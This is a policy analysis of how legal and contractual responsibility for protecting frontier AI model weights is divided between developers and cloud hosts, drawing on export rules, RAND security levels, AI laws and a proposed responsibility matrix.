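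The current rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with remote access to chips. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 H200s reach the threshold,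 far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a host cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across sites. The rule also applies if a host starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights. According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), BIS also deleted its definition of model weights and the special rule for weights trained abroad on American chips. Without the classification, the storage conditions no longer apply to anything.

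It is less certain whether the October 2024 programme for data centres survived. Gayed writes that BIS removed the programme's framework from section 748.15, where it had been since 2024, but the same article also describes the change as the end of the programme's caps, which dated only from January 2025. Morrison Foerster names two provisions that BIS kept, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips, but not the data-centre programme. The programme has probably gone, along with Supplement No. 10.

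### Guarding against the customer

Most of Supplement No. 10 controlled who could own the host, where the host could put its chips, whom it could serve and what those customers could train, which had little to do with a developer's secrets. The November rule has a similar purpose. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments, and McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says Chinese companies could use the loophole. Under both rules, the government uses the host to watch the customer. A developer that rents machines is itself the customer, and it wants the host to guard its model weights.

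Monitoring customers for export compliance can conflict with protecting model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule warned cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the allied group to train a controlled model could make them accomplices if the customer exported it illegally. A host would have needed to see some of the customer's work to know whether it was training such a model. But a developer protecting its weights wants the host to see as little as possible, because any tool that lets the host's staff inspect a customer's machines could also expose the weights. The November rule creates less conflict because a host can count the chips a customer rents and look up its parent company without opening any files.

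The government and the developer do agree about theft by a hostile state. Paragraphs 14 and 15 would have helped against almost any thief, since a rate limit works the same way against all of them. The staff checks were narrower. An employee with no Chinese connections who took a bribe from a competitor in a friendly country would have passed them, and only the insider-threat programme might have caught the theft.

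The supplement would also have given a developer no right of its own to demand an audit or claim damages, so it would have had to rely on BIS to act. Despite the repeal, a developer could still get those rights by copying paragraph 15 into its contract with the host, perhaps with a combined limit for all interfaces.

BIS could still write similar duties into individual licences. The November rule created new licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which would give BIS many opportunities to do so. But qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, and chips that stay in the United States need no export licence. These two cases cover the hosts that American developers are most likely to use.

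## Who must protect model weights under current AI rules

The AI Diffusion Rule would have made the owner of the chips responsible for protecting the weights stored on them. The AI laws that have since come into force make the developer responsible instead, even when another company owns and guards the building where the weights are stored. Most of these laws also let the developer decide how strong its defences should be, so people in the field often use RAND's scale to describe those defences.

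### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and asked roughly 30 experts which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes every measure from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure at the data centre |
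|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Rely on a cloud provider's ordinary site security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Admit only authorised people and log visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sweep the site for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
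| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep stored weights on a completely isolated network |

On rented machines, the host would have to carry out or allow every measure in the last column, but RAND addressed its recommendations to AI companies and left the roles of other parties to later work. It also warned that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. If a developer protects its own offices and software to SL4 but its host protects the machines only to SL2, a thief can target the machines.

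Developers do not have to publish their security level, so outsiders estimate it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, judged in May that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. If that is right, these companies can probably stop criminals but not a determined state.

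### The draft standard for SL5

RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a project at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to make it possible. Its participants come from AI developers, chip makers, data-centre operators and government. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the default path AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

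Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They plan for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts with years to spend and budgets of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. Their aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

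The design places "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave is in a single building, and only tested and signed code can run there. A physical limit slows any data leaving an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they could prevent theft with few drawbacks, and others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

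The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning that it adds guidance and values to NIST's existing controls. It therefore has the same weakness as a way to allocate responsibility, because most of its duties fall on "the organization". That works for a developer in its own building, but a rented site raises several problems:

- Only people with the highest of five in-house clearances may enter the protected area without an escort, and two must be present at all times. The host's technicians would need clearances or escorts, and the rule does not specify which company must provide them.
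- A chief security officer or site security manager approves the site. On a rented site, that person could work for either company.
- Control SA-4 requires contracts to allocate responsibility for security, which would be a natural place for a responsibility matrix. The draft's added guidance applies SA-4 to chips and shielded racks, not to hosting.

The draft requires developers to pass security requirements down to subcontractors, including fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. But it is voluntary, so a host has to accept those requirements only if its contract includes them.

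### Laws and bills

The main laws, and the bills that would add to them, divide the duty like this:

| Rule | Status | Who has the duty | Does it reach the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Developers that sign it | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | No |
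| Section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 | Law since December 2025, but needs a framework to take effect | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Yes |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Senate bill, reported in October 2026 | Contractors with large Pentagon AI deals | Only if it has such a deal |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, introduced in September 2026 | Developers | No |

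Article 55 of the AI Act binds the "provider" of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning the company that develops the model or puts it on the market, not the cloud provider. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the article makes no exception for infrastructure the developer rents. A developer could therefore be in breach if its host leaves a server room unlocked.

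Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 55 puts no duty on the host, although the NIS 2 Directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks in general.

Developers can use the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same attackers. The signatory must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, and restrict who can enter the data centres. On rented sites, only the host can restrict entry. A signatory must report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The developer may depend on its host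 to find out, so their contract needs a shorter deadline for the host to report breaches.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but the law does not set a minimum level of protection. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report it before then. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

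Illinois goes further. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes a state law that requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of weights. The law was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Section 1513 is the only law in the table that covers a company because it hosts weights. According to *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, a guide by the compliance vendor OSIbeyond, the law requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that protects AI assets, including model weights, against insider threats, tampering, theft and supply-chain risks. The requirements must increase with a system's importance to national security, and the Pentagon must build them on existing programmes such as CMMC. Congress asked for a plan by June 2026.

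The framework could be slow to arrive, because the Pentagon halted CMMC's next phase in July. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that this was partly because companies had trouble meeting the existing standards. A host has no duties under section 1513 until the Pentagon turns it into contract requirements.

Two senators want reporting rules sooner. Their bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to disclose who can reach their model weights, report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill could well cover some hosts, since Microsoft, AWS and Oracle signed agreements in May to provide AI on the Pentagon's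 classified networks. But it would cover them as AI contractors, so a host that only rented machines to such a contractor might not be covered.

The House bills focus more on what models can do than on preventing their theft. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the American AI Security Act would require developers to let the National Security Agency test powerful models before release, to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill had not reached a floor vote by 20 September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include rules on containing AI systems and hoped for a committee vote in September. Containment could help protect weights, since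 both depend on controlling what leaves the machines. On rented machines, containment would need the host's help.

The White House prefers voluntary arrangements, and its executive order of 2 June 2026 set up government reviews of frontier models but ruled out compulsory licensing. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that officials had no plans to publish the framework for those reviews, so a host cannot tell whether it has any role in them.

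### The CoSAI framework and NIST's overlays

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has tried to divide the work more fully. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved on 26 May, has five layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Example of a company's duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Why and how an organisation uses AI | The user organisation sets its policy |
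| AI information | Data and who may see it | The user organisation classifies its data |
| AI application | The product built on a model | The application developer checks inputs |
| AI platform | Machines and software that run models | The cloud company secures the computing infrastructure |
| AI model provider | Training and supplying the model | The model developer secures its training infrastructure |

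CoSAI's main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, though others may help. This is stricter than FedRAMP or the Cloud Controls Matrix, which both accept "shared" as an entry. The rule would have exposed the undestroyed disks in the insurer's supply chain, because someone would have had to name one company as accountable for destroying them.

The framework's own matrix does not follow the rule very well. It sets the five layers against four operating models: finished AI software, a managed AI platform, a platform for AI agents, and rented infrastructure. For rented infrastructure, every layer is marked "customer-owned" for the customer, which CoSAI defines as full accountability, and "provider-managed" for the provider, which CoSAI defines as owning and operating. A developer that rents machines could therefore read the matrix as giving each layer two owners.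 The detailed tables in the appendix are better because they make the cloud company accountable for computing infrastructure and the model developer accountable for the model's safety and security systems.

None of the tables has a row for model weights. CoSAI mentions model theft only in a sample prompt for having an AI system work out who owns that risk and several others. The tables could assign theft from a host's machine to two parties, because it is a failure of both infrastructure and model security. The developer and host would have to split the job of protecting the weights into smaller activities before the rule of one accountable party per activity could help them.

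CoSAI does not enforce anything either. It leaves penalties and liability to laws and contracts, and suggests evidence that each party should supply. For a cloud company, the minimum is a type 2 SOC 2 report, a summary of its penetration tests and deadlines for dealing with incidents.

In August 2025, NIST also proposed overlays for AI systems, covering five uses that include AI agents and the work of AI developers. It was still drafting them in early 2026. The overlays are guidance, so they bind a company only if a contract or another rule adopts them. They build on SP 800-53, which does not specify who carries out each control, so a developer and host would still need a separate responsibility matrix.

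### What developers promise and hosts accept

Many developers have voluntarily committed to protecting their model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares 12 companies' policies and lists weight security as a common element. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, recommends protection roughly equal to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do. These commitments do not bind an outside host.

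Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard in a partner's environment with different safeguards. But Anthropic could satisfy this with an internal document, so outsiders would not learn which duties its partners had accepted.

Amazon both develops and hosts frontier models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Amazon's account of how AWS protects the models Amazon develops. The servers have confidential-computing features, each cluster has an isolated network, and AWS encrypts the copies of a model saved during training. Another developer could ask AWS for the same protections, but Amazon does not promise them to other companies in this account.

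In its standard customer agreement, AWS promises only reasonable and appropriate measures to help customers secure their content. The customer must configure the services properly and protect its own accounts. For most claims, the agreement caps AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A frontier developer has probably negotiated better terms, but companies generally keep such contracts private.

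### Should the law bind the host too?

Binding only the developer gives a regulator one company to hold responsible. The developer knows which files are its weights and how dangerous they would be in the wrong hands. It also chooses the host and can write security duties into the contract. A host with thousands of customers may not know that it is storing a frontier model's weights, especially if the developer has encrypted them. In June, Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the responsibility to safeguard models on AI companies.

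A government can also act quickly when one company is answerable. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic turned both models off worldwide because it could not exclude only foreign users at short notice, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The dispute was about use of the models rather than theft, but the government had to deal with only one company to stop access everywhere.

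The case for binding the host is that the developer cannot do the host's part in protecting the weights. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that a cloud company's administrators with full privileges can read a machine's memory and extract the weights. The risk is greater when a model is serving users than during training. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that training usually runs on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while models in use are spread over rented chips and shared data centres. The same weights can stay there unchanged through millions of requests, which gives a thief plenty of time to steal them.

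Technology may reduce the need to trust the host. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends confidential computing for partnerships between AI companies and cloud providers because it can keep even cloud administrators away from protected data. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal by the company OPAQUE to release weights only to approved machines, though its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that the commercial security model for such chips excludes physical attacks. Someone must therefore still monitor the host's staff, who have physical access to the machines.

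A contract can cover much of this, but it works best for a developer with enough bargaining power to insist on inspections. It also does little for the public, who could be harmed if the weights are stolen but can't sue under the contract. A host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft may also compete with the developer whose weights it holds.

The law could make the developer responsible for its weights wherever they are, and the host directly responsible for the buildings, hardware and administrators that only it controls. DORA does something similar by keeping banks responsible for their outsourced services while letting the authorities inspect critical providers. This would be more useful than giving both companies the same general duty, which each could expect the other to fulfil.

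Even that may not be enough against the strongest states. Thiergart thinks SL5 will need AI developers, the largest cloud companies and the government to work together. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026), arguing that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility. Section 1513 could be a start because it covers both developers and hosts, but the Pentagon still has to decide which of them is responsible for what.

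## A responsibility matrix for frontier weights on rented computers

Current law mostly leaves a developer and its host to divide responsibility for protecting model weights. No published matrix appears to do this for them, though a few documents come fairly close.

CoSAI makes whoever serves a model to users responsible for running it in an isolated or confidential environment. But a developer that rents raw machines serves its own model, so this duty would fall on the developer, not the host.

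*At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a blog post by Oracle, which hosts AI models, mentions weights and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). It puts them in one layer with the chips and the virtualisation software, and who is responsible for that layer depends on how the customer obtains and runs the model. Oracle presents this as a practical lens, not a formal standard. The layer also concerns the integrity of the files, which copying them does not affect.

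Official work is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among model owners, model users and data-centre operators in a NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. They report that AI data centres lack established security standards, and they leave buildings, staff and suppliers to a separate project. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for a data-centre security standard, any of which might eventually divide the duties.

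### Ten controls and three companies

The matrix below is an original application of the schemes described in earlier sections. No company or regulator has adopted it.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a cloud company's cluster, in a building that a third firm owns, much as CoreWeave keeps machines in Core Scientific's buildings. The developer has a contract with the cloud company, which has a contract with the building owner. The cluster is used only for training, so it runs no public service.

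Each row has one accountable party, following CoSAI's rule. That party answers for the result even if another company does the work. The deadlines and other details are invented.

| Control | Accountable | What the others must supply | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the data hall | Host | Building owner: guards and entry records | AI Diffusion Rule, which made the chip owner answer for the building |
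| Vetting of people who touch the hardware | Host | Building owner: checks on its own staff. Developer: the standard to meet | Defense Department staff rules |
| Firmware integrity | Host | Developer: a list of versions it accepts | Draft SL5 standard |
| Isolation from other customers | Host | Developer: a list of the machines that hold weights | PCI DSS rules for shared systems |
| Encryption keys | Developer | Host: machines with confidential computing switched on | Cloud Controls Matrix, CEK-08 |
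| Researchers' accounts | Developer | Host: a login service that blocks disabled accounts within a minute | FedRAMP, AC-2 |
| Limits on outgoing data | Host | Developer: the limit and a list of permitted connections | AI Diffusion Rule, paragraph 15 |
| Log review | Developer | Host: its own records and the building owner's | Defense Department split between provider and cyber defenders |
| Incident notice | Host | Building owner: notice to both companies at once. Developer: a contact who answers at any hour | Defense Department one-hour rule |
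| Disposal of disks | Host | Building owner: a promise that its staff will not handle them | DORA rules on subcontractors |

The building owner has no rows because the developer has no contract with it. The host chose the building and can pass duties down to the owner. The developer should still get a right to inspect the building, as banks are expected to have with their subcontractors under DORA.

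Firmware is the software built into a machine's parts, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Guo and Tomlinson count malicious firmware among the most significant threats because it can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. An earlier customer of the same physical server could have planted it. The developer can't know who had the machine before, so the host has to be responsible for the firmware.

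The developer calculates an outgoing data rate at which copying the weights would take more than six months, and the host enforces that limit across all connections combined. The one-hour notice period starts when the host suspects a theft, so the host can't delay notice by being slow to decide whether one occurred, as the Defense Department rule allows.

The second half of the matrix covers proof and consequences:

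| Control | Evidence | Who checks | If the duty is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the data hall | Entry records set against the approved list | A FedRAMP-recognised assessor, yearly | The developer may leave and recover prepaid fees |
| Vetting | Date and type of each person's check | The same assessor | The host bars the person that day |
| Firmware integrity | A signed report each time a machine starts | The developer's software | The developer sends that machine no key |
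| Isolation | Break-in tests every six months | Outside testers | The host moves the developer to separate machines at its own cost |
| Encryption keys | A record of every key release | The developer's auditor | A regulator may fine the developer |
| Researchers' accounts | The list of leavers set against the dates their accounts closed | The developer's auditor | The host may suspend overdue accounts |
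| Limits on outgoing data | Monthly attempts to send out a dummy file | Testers from both companies | The host disconnects the cluster until it has fixed the limit |
| Log review | A list of mismatches and their explanations | The developer's auditor | A regulator may fine the developer |
| Incident notice | A timed drill every year | The developer | The host pays an agreed sum for each hour of delay |
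| Disposal of disks | Each disk's serial number and a signed record of its destruction | The developer's staff, who watch a sample | The developer destroys the key to the missing disk, and the host pays for an investigation |

Most of these remedies stop an activity rather than impose a financial penalty, because money cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights. The matrix covers only the companies' obligations to each other. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the developer would still have to answer to the regulator for the host's mistakes.

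### Encryption keys and weights in use

Keeping the encryption keys protects the developer's stored weights, but not weights in use, because each machine has to decrypt them. On ordinary rented machines, the host can then read them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), control of the virtualisation layer or the host's operating system is enough to do this, and so is physical access.

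Confidential computing changes this. On recent Nvidia chips paired with a suitable processor, releasing a key could work like this:

1. The machine starts, and its hardware measures the firmware and software it is loading.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built into it. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. The developer's key server, on the developer's own premises, compares the report with the list of accepted versions.
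4. If they match, the server sends the decryption key to the protected part of the machine. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The machine decrypts the weights there, out of reach of the virtualisation layer.

The developer can therefore take over one of the host's duties:

| Duty | Ordinary machines | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the host's administrators from reading weights in memory | Host, by controlling its own staff | Developer, by refusing keys to machines that fail the check |
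| Stop physical attacks on the chips | Host | Host |
| Get flaws in the chips' protections fixed | Does not arise | Host, which buys the chips and can press the maker |

The change in the first row is the most valuable. On ordinary machines, the company that might read the weights is also responsible for preventing it, and the developer has to trust that it does. With confidential computing, the developer can check for itself every time a machine starts.

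The overhead is small when running a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. The benchmarking paper describes software and configuration changes that remove most of the overhead. Training a frontier model moves far more data between machines, and those connections would need encryption too, so the overhead could well be higher.

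The protection also has gaps. The benchmarking paper describes the weights as encrypted even in the GPU's memory, but *CloakLM* reports that they are stored there as plain text behind an access control, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation. *CloakLM* is more specific about the mechanism, so a cautious developer should assume plain text. Software on the host still couldn't read the weights, but somebody who physically attacked the chip might. Such an attack would be difficult, though perhaps not for a state, because the memory is inside the same package as the processor.

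Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on protections in the server's main processor. They also warn that current chips cannot stop a compromised host from combining permitted operations to extract the weights.

The developer should run the key server itself. Chip makers and cloud companies build commercial confidential-computing services together, and if the host's own service checked the attestations, the developer would again have to trust the host.

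An outage at the key server could stop the training run, though, because every replacement machine needs a key. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures occur daily, and sometimes hourly, in the largest AI data centres. The SL5 draft calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights or their keys, which would be impractical for each replacement. The two people could instead approve each change to the list of accepted versions and let the server release keys automatically.

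The full entry might read:

> The developer holds the keys and releases them only to machines that pass its check. The host keeps confidential computing switched on, installs the chip maker's security fixes within 14 days and protects the machines from physical attack.

### Logs from two sides

The host can see what happens to the hardware, and its records show who entered the data hall, which parts a technician replaced and how much data left the building, while the developer can see who logged in, which jobs ran and which files they opened. Confidential computing sharpens this division by keeping the host from looking inside the developer's machines.

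Suppose a technician removes a server from the data center. The host's records show a valid repair order for a faulty machine. The developer's records show that a machine dropped out of the training run, which happens every day. Neither company has a reason to worry until somebody compares the two sets of records and finds that the server was working normally when the technician removed it.

An entry that only said "logs: shared" would leave out the comparison, so the row needs to be split:

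| Task | Accountable |
|---|---|
| Record door entries, repairs and disk changes | Host |
| Record logins to the servers' management controllers | Host |
| Record researchers' logins, jobs and access to weight files | Developer |
| Copy the host's records to the developer within a minute | Host |
| Warn the host about planned large transfers | Developer |
| Compare the two sets and ask about mismatches | Developer |
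| Explain a mismatch within four hours | Host |

A management controller is a small processor on each server that lets administrators restart, update and repair the server remotely. It runs independently of the operating system, so the developer's software can't record what people do through it.

Some of the host's records are about its own staff, and a dishonest administrator could change them. Copying them out within a minute prevents later changes but does not stop somebody from making a false entry. The comparison would catch some of those. For example, a technician who leaves no record still takes the server offline, which the developer will notice.

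The developer shouldn't send its full records in return. They could reveal the size of the model and how the developer trains it, and the host may be a competitor. The host can't share records about its other customers either. Each side therefore sends as little as possible, and the developer has to do the comparison. A thief on the developer's security team could ignore a mismatch, so the host should report any mismatch that stays open for a day to someone at the developer outside that team.

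### Weak baselines, leaks and out-of-date entries

Most of the borrowed schemes protect things like government records, bank data and card numbers. They were generally not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service that wants one particular file. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind common standards, including SP 800-53 and SOC 2, fail for frontier training. It deals with data centres that have one owner and one tenant, so it does not address how to divide duties.

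A matrix assigns tasks, and the companies can set the required strength separately, for example by adding a RAND security level to each row. The SL5 draft also starts from SP 800-53, and the complete version is intended to build on the Defense Department's level 6. But a company may not be able to do the tasks it is assigned. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out the most capable states. Their design also cuts the network off from the outside world, unlike an ordinary rented cluster. The matrix is probably suitable for SL3 and much of SL4, but not for SL5.

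A detailed matrix could also help a thief. An entry that makes the host responsible for the door reveals very little, but one that lists the data limit on each connection and the hours when somebody reviews alerts would be very useful. The companies can keep the names of the owners in one document and the settings in another that few people may read. SP 800-53 already provides for this in its purchasing control, SA-4, which asks for contract terms on protecting security documents. An automated gap check could still run on the identifiers alone. However, fewer readers will notice a mistake in the settings.

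Clusters also change faster than the documents that describe them. Guo and Tomlinson criticise snapshot-based audits for this reason and call for automated, real-time logging. The rows in this matrix describe duties, not individual machines, so they stay the same when a server is replaced. The attestation checks each server whenever it starts, and the combined limit on outgoing data covers even connections nobody listed. The companies would still need to review the matrix when they add a site, a subcontractor, a new type of chip or a new way to reach the weights.

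### If the host is the threat

Seven of the ten rows depend on the host, which may have its own reasons to want the weights. Habryka raised this problem in a November 2025 LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic's safety policy promised strong protection against several kinds of thief, including corporate espionage teams, but its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

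Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same security standard in cloud environments as elsewhere. Clinton and Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, pointed to an update that had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the policy. Karnofsky thought "insider" could include people at the host, while Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

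They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year, while Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve it at all. Karnofsky's view seems more plausible for the near term, since a theft would be a crime and could drive away the host's other customers, but the incentive grows with the value of the weights.

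With a responsibility matrix, the two sides would have had to settle the meaning of "insider" before the weights moved to rented computers, because the vetting row has to specify whose staff it covers. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a separate Frontier Compliance Framework now covers weight protection and serves as the company's compliance document for SB 53, while its safety policy remains voluntary.

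A matrix cannot make a host guard against its own executives, but it can reduce what the developer has to take on trust. The developer holds the keys, checks the firmware reports and gets its own copy of the logs. The rows on entry, vetting and disks are weaker because the host controls most of the evidence for them. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had access to cameras or tamper-proof records of who reached its machines, and even those might not show whether the host had been honest about where the machines were. For these rows, the developer could post its own staff at the site, at least while the most valuable models are there.

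### If the host refuses

A few large companies own most of the suitable clusters, and they could reject these terms as some providers once rejected PCI DSS audits. But a frontier developer has more bargaining power than a small shop. A host that gets most of its revenue from one customer, as CoreWeave did from Microsoft in 2024, can hardly refuse that customer's terms. Anthropic could also move work among its three hosts, although each additional host adds more copies of the weights to protect.

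Much of the matrix should also be easy for a host to accept. A host that already has FedRAMP High and PCI DSS assessments could reuse the evidence for several rows. The more expensive requests are the right to inspect the building, prompt copies of the host's records and payment for late notice. If the host refuses inspections, the developer can accept an independent assessor, as DORA allows when an audit would affect other customers. The developer should not give up confidential computing or control of the keys, because without them it would have to rely on the host's assurances.

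Liability is probably less important to negotiate, since even a standard cap like AWS's, which is based on a year's fees, could be very large for a frontier training cluster. The developer would have more trouble proving that the host's failure caused the theft, and the copied records would help with that.

A smaller developer is unlikely to get special terms. It can still keep its own keys, rent machines that support confidential computing, and choose a host whose certificates already cover most of the physical security rows of the matrix.

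### Which instrument suits which row

No single instrument suits all ten rows, and the contract should require the other documents so that losing one counts as a breach.

| Instrument | Rows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Entry, isolation, disks | These duties are much the same for every customer and change slowly, so one assessor can check them for everybody |
| Attestation report | Researchers' accounts, log review | An auditor can test a sample over several months, and the host gets some evidence about the developer's side |
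| Contract term | Firmware, keys, outgoing data, notice to the developer | The settings are specific and secret, and the developer needs to be able to act at once |
| Licence condition or law | Vetting, notice to the government | Private companies can't see everything a government knows about a person, and the public is not a party to the contract |

The vetting in the last row of the table is the hardest to arrange. For a data centre abroad, the US government could attach vetting rules to chip exports, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Within the United States, where export licences do not apply, it would need a defence contract or a new law to impose such rules. Until then, the developer would have to write the vetting standard into its contract and accept ordinary commercial background checks.
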